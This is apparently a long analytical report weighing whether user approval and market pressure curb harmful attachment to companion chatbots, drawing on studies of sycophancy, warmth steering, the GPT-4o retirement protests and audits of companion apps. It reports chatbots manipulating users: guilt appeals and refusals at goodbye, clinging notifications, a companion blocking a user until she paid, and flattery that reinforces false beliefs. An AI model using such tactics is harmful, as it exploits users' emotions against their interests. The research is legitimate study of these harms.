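Even if the benefits are modest, that alone doesn't justify someone else deciding for the user. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI internally describes its policy as "Treat our adult users like adults". He said ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but should flirt with an adult who asks for it. A month later, when critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, Altman answered that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to age limits on films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

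Altman runs the company that would profit, but the argument is much older than chatbots. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain adults only to prevent harm to others, partly because people know and care more about their own lives than officials do. Official judgments about which attachments are healthy also have a poor record. American psychiatry, for example, classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973.

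Critics reply that a user's approval can reflect only that user's view at the time, not the views of minors, families or the user's later self.

Mill excluded children from the principle, and Altman also makes an exception for minors. That exception works only if the company can tell who is a minor. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age-checking system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, about 12 million of them would get the adult version.

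Harm to users' families is a harder case. Mill's principle allows society to prevent harm to others, but adults often disappoint their relatives, for example by taking up a time-consuming hobby or moving abroad, and few people think the law should stop them. A wife who misses her husband's conversation has a real loss, but perhaps it doesn't entitle her to a say in which apps he uses. A small child whose father no longer pays attention has a much stronger claim.

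Defenders can point out that subscriptions renew every month, so a user's later self also gets to decide. A user who makes a twelfth payment has lived with the consequences of the first eleven and still wants to continue. Critics answer that a year of attachment may have changed the person who is deciding. A user who has lost touch with friends during that year has more reason to keep the chatbot, and renewing would then be a sensible response to a bad situation that the chatbot helped create.

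De Freitas takes a position between the two, arguing that attachment can be beneficial and that designers should keep the features that support it, such as constant availability and empathy. They should remove features that exploit the user's urge to look after the chatbot, such as guilt appeals and pretended distress at a goodbye. The objection from paternalism is much weaker against this rule because, although an adult may well want a companion, few people ask for one that makes them feel guilty about ending a conversation.

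### How outsiders could make a company pay

The second claim doesn't require users to judge well, but someone other than the user must learn of the harm, then connect it with a particular product, expect to lose something by staying involved, and act. The resulting loss must also be large enough, which meant more than $60 per user in the invented example.

**Reputation** works through people who haven't yet bought the product. A family or a doctor speaks out, journalists report it, and prospective users or their parents stay away. For this to happen, they need to hear the product's name and believe the same thing could happen in their own home. A company that sells many things, like OpenAI, has the most to lose, because a scandal over companionship can drive customers away from its other products. A solo developer with a little-known app can close it and release another under a new name.

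**App stores** can remove an app, as happened to Talkie, or raise its age rating. A store can check an app for sexual content and read its reviews, but it can't easily tell whether a particular user has stopped going out. It has a reason to act because parents and politicians may blame it for what it distributes, but it also takes a commission on what users spend in the app.

**Advertisers** don't want their brands near anything shameful. They can see what a newspaper prints beside their ads, but chats are private, so they depend on leaked screenshots and press reports. An advertiser who leaves hurts the company only if no one else buys the space at the same price. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adults on ChatGPT's cheaper tiers may see ads and that teenagers currently see none. This spares teenagers the ads, but it also means there is no advertiser who could stop paying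 for their chats.

**Insurers** could charge a company more for liability cover, or refuse to cover harm from companion features. They can demand information that the public never sees, such as how the chatbot responds to a user in crisis. But an insurer cares about claims it may have to pay, and harms such as lost sleep or neglected friendships cost it nothing unless someone can sue over them.

Investors probably have the best information and the most power, especially over a company that loses money. They care about harm to the extent that it threatens the value of their stake.

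Investors and others pushed back against OpenAI's plan for erotica, known as "adult mode". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the company announced the feature in October 2025, delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Staff had doubts, and some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Its advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and some warned about unhealthy emotional attachment. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

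Defenders of market feedback can fairly claim this case. People other than complaining users helped stop adult mode before its release, partly because of the attachment it might cause. It isn't a clean test, because engineers were also struggling to keep illegal material out of the model's output and the age checks were unreliable. Investors objected to taking a risk for little revenue, but the same reasoning could favour a feature that keeps millions of subscribers attached. The Next Web notes that smaller, less scrutinised companies already sell erotic chat, so stopping adult mode has probably displaced some would-be users to these laxer rivals.

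A penalty must also depend on which design a company uses. Suppose a scandal costs every companion company $80 per user because the public doesn't distinguish between them. That is more than the $60 the clinging design earns, but a company with the mild design loses the $80 too, so no company gains by switching to it. The penalty can change the design only if a company expects switching to reduce its loss from the scandal by at least $60.

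### When clinging drives users away

Companies may also have a selfish reason not to make their chatbots too clingy. Users get tired of a chatbot that acts hurt whenever they say goodnight, and they leave. Their leaving gives the company direct feedback, which works even if nobody outside the chat knows about the problem.

How much protection comes from annoyed users quitting depends on how much longer clinging keeps everyone else. In the invented example, the clinging design kept users for twelve months and the mild one kept them for six. Suppose clinging also annoys some users so much that they quit after one month. The company would still earn more from clinging unless about 55% or more of users quit that way. If clinging kept the remaining users for only one extra month, the company would earn less from it than from the mild design once more than one in six quit early.

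A company's self-interest therefore rules out crude tactics that gain little. It does much less to prevent clingy chatbot behavior that users enjoy, and a company that tests several designs and keeps the most profitable one will tend to end up with that behavior. The farewell tactics De Freitas describes did prolong chats, but longer chats don't prove that users are happy, since people also stay to argue.

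### Where the two cases part

Four questions divide the two sides, and evidence can bear on all of them.

1. Do users approve of attachment that harms them? If defenders are right, harmed users should mostly complain, give bad ratings or leave. Critics expect many of them to pay, praise the product and protest when the company makes it less intimate.
2. Does the approval last? People who look back after months of use, or after quitting, may be glad of the time they spent or may regret it. Widespread regret would suggest that approval at the time was a poor guide.
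3. Do the costs to minors and families reach the company? A parent can cancel a card or complain to an app store, but only after finding out what is going on.
4. Is indirect feedback large enough and well aimed? To help users, the loss has to fall more heavily on companies with harmful designs than on the rest, and not simply send users to a worse product.

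## Do users approve of attachment that harms them?

To answer this properly, researchers would have to measure approval and harm in the same people, and most studies measure only one. Ratings and protests show approval, but harm usually comes after the chat has ended or falls on someone who wasn't in it. The study that comes closest to measuring both looked at a general assistant, not a companion app.

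### What users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users worse off by the users' own standards, in any of three ways:

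- The user comes to believe something false, for example because the chatbot confirms that colleagues are conspiring against them.
- The user hands over a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user hands over a personal decision, for instance by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

They also rated four conditions that might make such outcomes more likely: attachment to the chatbot, reliance on it, treating it as an authority, and vulnerability (such as being in a crisis).

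Language models read users' conversations to protect their privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Users seemed severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three outcomes, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The risk also rose with the user's attachment.

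To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. As critics of the market would predict, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three outcomes received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

When a conversation contains signs that the harm actually happened, users' approval depends on the kind of harm. Users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Users who had acted against their own values because of what the chatbot said gave far fewer. Some had sent a message that the chatbot drafted and regretted it immediately, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

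So users seem to rate a chatbot lower for harm they notice, as defenders of the market expect, but a false belief is hard for the believer to notice. This contrast partly comes from the method, though, because the signs of a regrettable action often included the user saying they regretted it, and someone who has just complained is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a conversation when they rated it. A man who asks for a message to win back his ex-girlfriend may press thumbs-up because it is beautifully written, before he learns what she thought of it. He also never saw the more cautious answer that he might have liked just as much. Many users never rate anything, and those who do may not resemble the rest. The comparison also covers the three outcomes and not attachment itself, so it doesn't show that attached users give better ratings.

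Still, a company that watched only its ratings would get no warning from most of these conversations. Companies also use ratings to train chatbots, often through a preference model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores then steer the chatbot's training. If the preference model learned to score harmful conversations highly because users liked them, the chatbot could get worse without anyone at the company intending it.

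Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out harmful answers of the three kinds. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked its preferred answer from larger and larger batches. If it favoured harmful answers, it would have picked them more often as the batches grew. The share of harmful answers among its picks hardly changed, so the preference model neither favoured them, as the raw ratings might have suggested, nor selected against them. The result is rough because the model that graded the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

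An average rating can also hide disagreement between users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and their comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The posts were from the second half of 2025 and matched search terms related to flattery. Many users found flattery irritating and wanted the chatbot to get to the point. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out its affirmation.

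A company that follows the majority of its users might therefore protect the most vulnerable ones by accident, but only if the majority cares enough to complain and the minority doesn't complain more loudly.

### Replies to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, a reply that keeps them talking goes against their stated wish to leave. Farewells are therefore a better test than ratings of whether users stay because they want to.

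De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. The share rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half among some of the longest, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to try to stop them leaving.

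The researchers then audited six apps, using GPT-4o to play the user in 200 short chats on each. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye, and two of the researchers classified each reply to the goodbye. On the five ordinary companion apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, the well-being app from the six-week student trial, produced none, so companies can evidently avoid these replies.

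The audit can't measure how often real users get such replies, because a machine wrote the user's side. But it shows that the replies come early, before anyone could have grown attached.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how the replies affect people by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie either replied with a plain goodbye or used one of five tactics copied from the audited apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies, imagined it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using that app.

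| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | – | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| A refusal to let the user go | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| A claim to need the user | 21% | 42 | 70 |

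(A reply could use more than one tactic. The audit also found a few replies that ignored the goodbye, which the experiments left out.)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did, but not because people enjoyed the conversation. When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, they stayed out of curiosity. Anger also made people write more, often to correct the chatbot or tell it off, but it didn't make them stay longer. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot before they left.

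Defenders of the market can point to the last column as evidence that companies have a selfish reason for restraint. Intention to quit rose by 28 points when the chatbot refused to let the user go and by 24 when it claimed to need them, and participants also said they would speak badly of the app. One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and possessive.

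Critics can point to the hint, which kept people chatting longest without raising their intention to quit. The most common tactic in the audit, "You're leaving already?", didn't measurably raise it either. A company testing for profit would probably choose these two over the cruder tactics. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so users don't have to be attached for it to work.

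It is odd, then, that the audited apps used the crude tactics so often. The companies may not have tested them. Regular users may also mind them less than survey participants do, since someone who picked a jealous boyfriend character may like being told they can't leave.

Even the most effective tactic extended conversations by less than a minute and a half, and the participants were paid and had only just started talking to Jessie. They rated their intention to quit an imaginary app, and a rise of 28 points on that scale doesn't mean that 28% of customers would leave. These results therefore can't show whether clinging to users benefits a company in the long run. They do show that longer use, which companies can easily mistake for approval, sometimes comes from people who are annoyed and trying to end the conversation.

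### When a company takes the attachment away

Users' approval is most visible when a company removes something they valued. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023. Users mourned the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed, according to earlier research that Lai (2026) summarises in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. De Freitas and colleagues also mention the grief, but neither they nor Lai reports how many users protested.

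The evidence on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, is much better. Wu (2026) traces the model's history in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users too much. On 7 August it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

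*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users attached to GPT-4o called its successors cold and soulless. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours after a flood of requests from paying customers. GPT-4o returned as an option for them, but GPT-5 remained the default, so the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) calls this a partial restoration. Direct feedback quickly moved OpenAI away from the choice it thought healthier.

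The restored GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's paid programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

#### How many people protested

Nobody knows how many people objected in total, but two studies counted posts on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o:

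- Lai gathered 1,482 posts in English from 6 to 14 August 2025. Only 381 accounts had written them.
- Wu gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. They came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each on average.

These are minimum figures, because most people who miss a chatbot don't post about it on X under a particular hashtag. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, since it appears to include free users, who couldn't.

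OpenAI gave way to protesters in August 2025 but not in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The number of posts doesn't explain the difference, because in Wu's data posting peaked around the final retirement. The hashtag was new in August, though, so the count probably misses more of the first protest. By February few people were using the model, and OpenAI had given two weeks' notice. It had also made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable and let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth. OpenAI said the earlier feedback had directly shaped these changes, so the protesters did make later models somewhat more like the one they lost.

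A few supporters haven't given up on GPT-4o. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save the model was still going in October, eight months after its retirement. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model for others to run, so that the company would no longer have to.

#### What the protesters wanted

It would be wrong to treat all of this as the voice of emotional dependence. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, while 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users objected mainly to having no choice. Wu found a similar mixture. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's manner or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.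 (A post could give two reasons. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, sort the posts.)

The reasons users give for protesting may also understate their attachment, since people who expect mockery for loving a chatbot have good reason to talk about rights instead. On 15 July 2026, when new national rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in China, at least two large platforms removed companions that users had created. Users complained in groups, and some sued. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"; 姜, 2026) reports that protesters insisted they weren't emotionally dependent and were defending their digital property. Yet the people 姜 interviewed spoke of love, and one still fell asleep rereading her old chats.

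A month later, the Chinese platforms had not responded publicly. When a company believes the law requires a change, its users' anger gives it much less reason to reverse that change.

Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether GPT-4o had harmed the protesters, so the case shows that people approve of attachment, but not that they approve of attachment that harms them, as the critics' premise requires. Users' grief doesn't show whether the attachment was harmful either, because people mourn both good friends and bad habits. Losing a companion overnight is also a harm in itself, and here the safer choice caused it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions one researcher's suggestion that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the product itself causes some of the feedback that a company receives about it.

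That is a reason to discount the protests as evidence of what is good for users. A company still has to respond to them, though, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had no comparable reason to campaign.

### Users who see the harm and stay

In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years, some on dedicated apps such as Replika and Nomi, others on ChatGPT or Claude. The participants could list the harms of their attachment at length, although critics often suppose that satisfied users don't notice them.

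One woman called her emotional dependence on ChatGPT her biggest concern, adding "I am not blind." Another participant, a self-described positive advocate for AI, wanted researchers to name addiction explicitly as a harm. Others worried about flattery, or that a chatbot would reflect any delusion back because it has only the information its user gives it. Several reported sexual or violent content they hadn't asked for, and one had nightmares about it.

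They still used AI companions and managed the risks themselves. One man regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model. Others asked the chatbot for criticism so that it wouldn't simply agree with them.

These participants had noticed the harm and knew the chatbot was causing it. A defender can argue that they weighed the harm and judged the companionship worth it, while a critic can reply that a person who calls herself dependent is giving a reason she can't leave. Both may be right about different participants, and it is hard to tell from an interview which explanation fits which person.

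Some participants did punish particular companies. One deleted a Nomi companion after two or three weeks because it kept turning sexual, and another left Nomi because its developers became confrontational with anyone who raised a problem. A third said that losing his companion would be very hard and that he would look for another platform. Such direct feedback can reward a better-behaved app, but it does little to reduce dependence, because users take their dependence with them to the next app.

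Complaints didn't always get through either. Participants described developers who suggested that users were to blame for the unwanted content, deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions. These accounts are one-sided, but if they are accurate, some companies were discarding feedback that users gave them directly.

Participants also counted clumsy safety measures among the harms. When one wrote about a feeling, ChatGPT switched to its safety system, its tone changed, and a badge appeared at the bottom of the screen. The participant felt stigmatised and punished, and filed a complaint against OpenAI under American disability law. Another reported that filters reacted to ordinary talk about women's sexual health.

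The interviewees accepted some forms of protection. Several supported age limits, and one supported intervention when a user is suicidal, as long as the companion kept its personality. One preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which warn users without changing how the chatbot talks. So before a company gives in to protests against a safety measure, it needs to find out whether users object to any interference with an attachment that harms them, or to bad treatment under this particular measure.

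Eom and colleagues recruited only from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and offered no payment, which favours people who are engaged, articulate and mostly positive about their companions. Users who had recognised a harm and given up companions altogether had little reason to be on those forums, so nearly everyone in the sample had stayed. The interviews therefore show that some users see harm and stay, but not how common this is among all users who come to recognise a harm.

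## Does the approval last?

Ratings and protests show what users think while they are attached to the chatbot. Critics also claim that using it harms people later. If so, users should enjoy it less over time or end up worse off than they expected. Testing this requires following the same people for weeks or months, ideally with chatbots assigned at random.

### Setting a chatbot's warmth by degrees

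The most detailed evidence comes from two trials that Kirk and colleagues ran with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people chatted for five to ten minutes on weekdays for a month. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The researchers set the chatbot's warmth by altering the internal computations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers, which captures the difference between relationship-seeking replies and cold, formal ones. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers makes the replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. Halving the vector halves the strength of the adjustment.

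They made five versions this way, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), where 0 left the model unchanged. A written instruction to be friendly would have been harder to adjust in even steps, and participants could have overridden it with their own messages. A check with 297 other people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the setting increased, and that it stayed coherent.

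Chance also decided whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier chats. This memory made little difference to most results, but warmth affected nearly everything the researchers asked about:

| Participants' answers (0–100 scale) | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
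| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Mood straight after a chat | +2.5 |
| Feeling that the chatbot understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These figures are averages over the month, except the last row, which gives answers at the end of it. The warm versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4, but only about half of that fall came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points out of 100 over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session.

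People at first overestimated how much more they would enjoy a warm chatbot, but they were right that they would enjoy it more, which gives defenders of the market some support. Kirk and colleagues argue that the overestimate matters for developers, who usually train models on preferences that people express after a single interaction, when warmth looks most attractive.

### Liking less and wanting more

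Pleasure in an experience (liking) and the desire to repeat it (wanting) normally rise and fall together. But in severe addictions to drugs or gambling, a person still wants and pursues something that gives less and less pleasure.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by the ratings after each chat, and wanting mainly by how sad participants felt when conversations ended, which they call separation distress. This distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Fading excitement alongside growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the same thing happens in good marriages. But participants also felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and this decline too was steeper with the warm versions.

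Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye after the study, and 44% did. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single chat, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them between the two trials. On average, warm versions didn't get clearly more farewells than cold ones.

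The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends. Liking and wanting both rose for 45%, while 23% wanted the chatbot more but liked it less. Overall, liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show the second pattern, more than the 23% who did.

The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person came to want the chatbot more and like it less. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one more person did.

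#### Why users' taste is a poor brake

Participants liked the moderately warm +0.5 version best. The warmer +1 version displayed emotion and claimed to have a life of its own, which may have put them off. So direct feedback does discourage extreme warmth.

However, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at moderate warmth, so a company that gave users the warmth they preferred would come close to the level that made them most attached. The industry may already be near that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025, found they had become more relationship-seeking each year, and put the typical 2025 model at about +0.3 on their scale.

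#### What the month did to people's health

Warmth made no discernible difference to participants' health, and the lift in mood after a warm chat shrank over the month. People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with people who had only one chat, the personal group was no worse off, while the political group seemed to have improved. The researchers suggest that the personal conversations took time from something more useful rather than doing direct damage. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a comparison between the two trials.

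### What a few minutes a day can't show

Even a participant who used the full ten minutes in every session spent only about three and a half hours with the chatbot over the month. OpenCharacter's heaviest users spent that long on the platform each day. If harm begins only when a chatbot crowds out sleep, work or friends, this trial was very unlikely to detect it.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If the chatbot badly harmed one participant in 500, that would be about four people in the main trial, too few to visibly move the average. The same rate in an app with ten million users would mean 20,000 people harmed. The participants were also ordinary adults under continuous monitoring who hadn't sought out a companion, so we can infer little from the trial about a vulnerable user who talks to a chatbot alone every night.

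Studies of people who chose to use a chatbot come closer to such users, but they lack random assignment. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for signs of overreliance, such as handing important judgements to the chatbot or having difficulty breaking off. At least one sign appeared in 63% of the 114 transcripts, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

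Overreliance and harm often appeared together, but many people showed overreliance without harm. Because a single sign anywhere in a transcript was enough to count, the 63% figure is less dramatic than it looks. Transcripts can also miss harm that users never mention to the chatbot.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Flattery differs from warmth, and users' approval of it may last longer. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults. The researchers instructed GPT-4o either to affirm the user's views and reasoning or to stay neutral, and in two of the studies they added a third version that challenged the user. They meant to keep the tone otherwise the same.

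In the first two studies, people said they valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI. But those who then discussed a personal problem with a flattering chatbot got more of both from it than others got from a neutral one.

In the third study, participants talked through a problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. After talking to the flattering version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and they were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. The effects were small, about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation respectively.

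In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas. By the end, users of the flattering version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

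They didn't spend less time with other people, though, and their mood and well-being were no worse. That counts against the idea that flattery quickly drives people out of company. (Chen and Hiniker cite another randomised trial, in which an AI companion did draw time and energy away from human relationships, but only for some groups.)

The fall in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They had also chosen dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the fall might be smaller in everyday chats.

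If the effect is real, users are unlikely to punish the product for it. Someone who has grown less satisfied with their friends will probably conclude that the friends now take more effort. Nothing in the experience suggests that the chatbot is the cause, since it still seems as understanding as ever. Participants felt more understood by the flattering version as the weeks went on, whereas in the trials by Kirk and colleagues that feeling declined. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two teams used different models and topics. People may tire of a chatbot's displays of affection sooner than they tire of being told they are right.

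In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each unlabeled version and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

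Participants chose after three exchanges with each version, long before any effect on friendships could appear. People sometimes want comfort, and 45% chose something else, so a market with several styles could serve both groups. But Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of personalities is unlikely to be enough. Their results support that conclusion for people who choose without knowing the consequences, and they suggest testing whether warnings would change the choice.

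### Trials and follow-ups that found less

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they talked about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Neither the format nor the subject had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

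People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Lonely people may talk more, so this doesn't show that the extra hours hurt them. The lack of effects doesn't show that chatbots in general are harmless, because the trial only compared ways of using a chatbot, but it is evidence against the idea that an appealing voice or intimate subjects will, by themselves, make most people dependent within a month.

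A parallel project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), analyzed more than 4 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon and concentrated among a small number of people. A trial of typical users therefore includes few of the people critics worry about most.

The three-week Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano gives defenders stronger evidence than a null result would. During the first two weeks, people who chatted with Replika reported a growing desire to connect with other people. Four weeks after the trial, according to De Freitas, the control group's word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. A companion wasn't unusually hard to stop using, at least for people who hadn't sought one out.

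Longer-term evidence is less reassuring, but also less rigorous. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research in which emotional reliance gradually deepened through stages familiar from human relationships. Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users found something similar among the 331 people who were still using chatbots at the end. At the start, 173 of them described their use in terms of companionship, and a year later 217 did.

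### The cost of leaving

When a user starts to enjoy a chatbot less, the company is hurt only if the user leaves. Economists call what a customer loses by changing suppliers a switching cost, and with companion chatbots much of this loss is emotional.

Suppose a user pays $10 a month for a companion chatbot but now gets only $8 of enjoyment from it. Cancelling would save them $2 a month. But if saying goodbye feels as bad as losing $15, cancelling pays off only after about eight months, and a user who thinks less far ahead will keep paying for something no longer worth its price. That user renews to avoid the pain of leaving, so the company can't take the renewal as evidence that staying is good for them.

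The interviews by Chen and Hiniker show how a chatbot can make leaving harder. Besides the pleas at parting, companions made users feel responsible for them. When one student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman visiting her boyfriend got notifications from her companion asking why she wasn't with it. Another woman's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her daily free messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more.

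Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns because they use people's urge to look after a relationship to benefit the product. They recommend that a companion accept a break-up gracefully. Still, six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships, four of them within three months. Most of the ongoing relationships had lasted more than six months. This could be because leaving gets harder over time, or because the people who enjoyed the relationship least left first.

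Users of general assistants face a different obstacle, the lack of a replacement. In a six-month study, *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used such assistants for emotional support, some of whom also kept diaries or joined focus groups. Diary entries recorded sessions of fifteen minutes to four hours. Several participants had lost therapy or couldn't afford it, including one who couldn't pay $200 for a session, and others didn't want to burden their friends. Many knew about the flattery and the risk of dependence but carried on because stopping meant losing support they couldn't get elsewhere.

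Leaving can also hurt physically and socially. One man who had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT, and often talked to her for hours, noticed what he called withdrawal after he cut back. When changes to the model altered her, he tried to move her to another platform but got "a xerox of a Xerox". Users of the app Soulmate also faced a loss they hadn't chosen when it shut down, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some of them reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep.

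These samples are small and include only people willing to discuss their attachment, so they can't show how often users feel trapped. They do show why not every renewal is a fresh endorsement. The same interviews also include a case where feedback worked. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues was moving away from character chatbot platforms because they had learned about the chatbots' manipulative goodbyes.

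### Whether regret reaches the company

Users who regret using a companion chatbot can cancel, ask for a refund or write a negative review. Companion companies publish very little about any of these, so little is known about how much this regret costs them.

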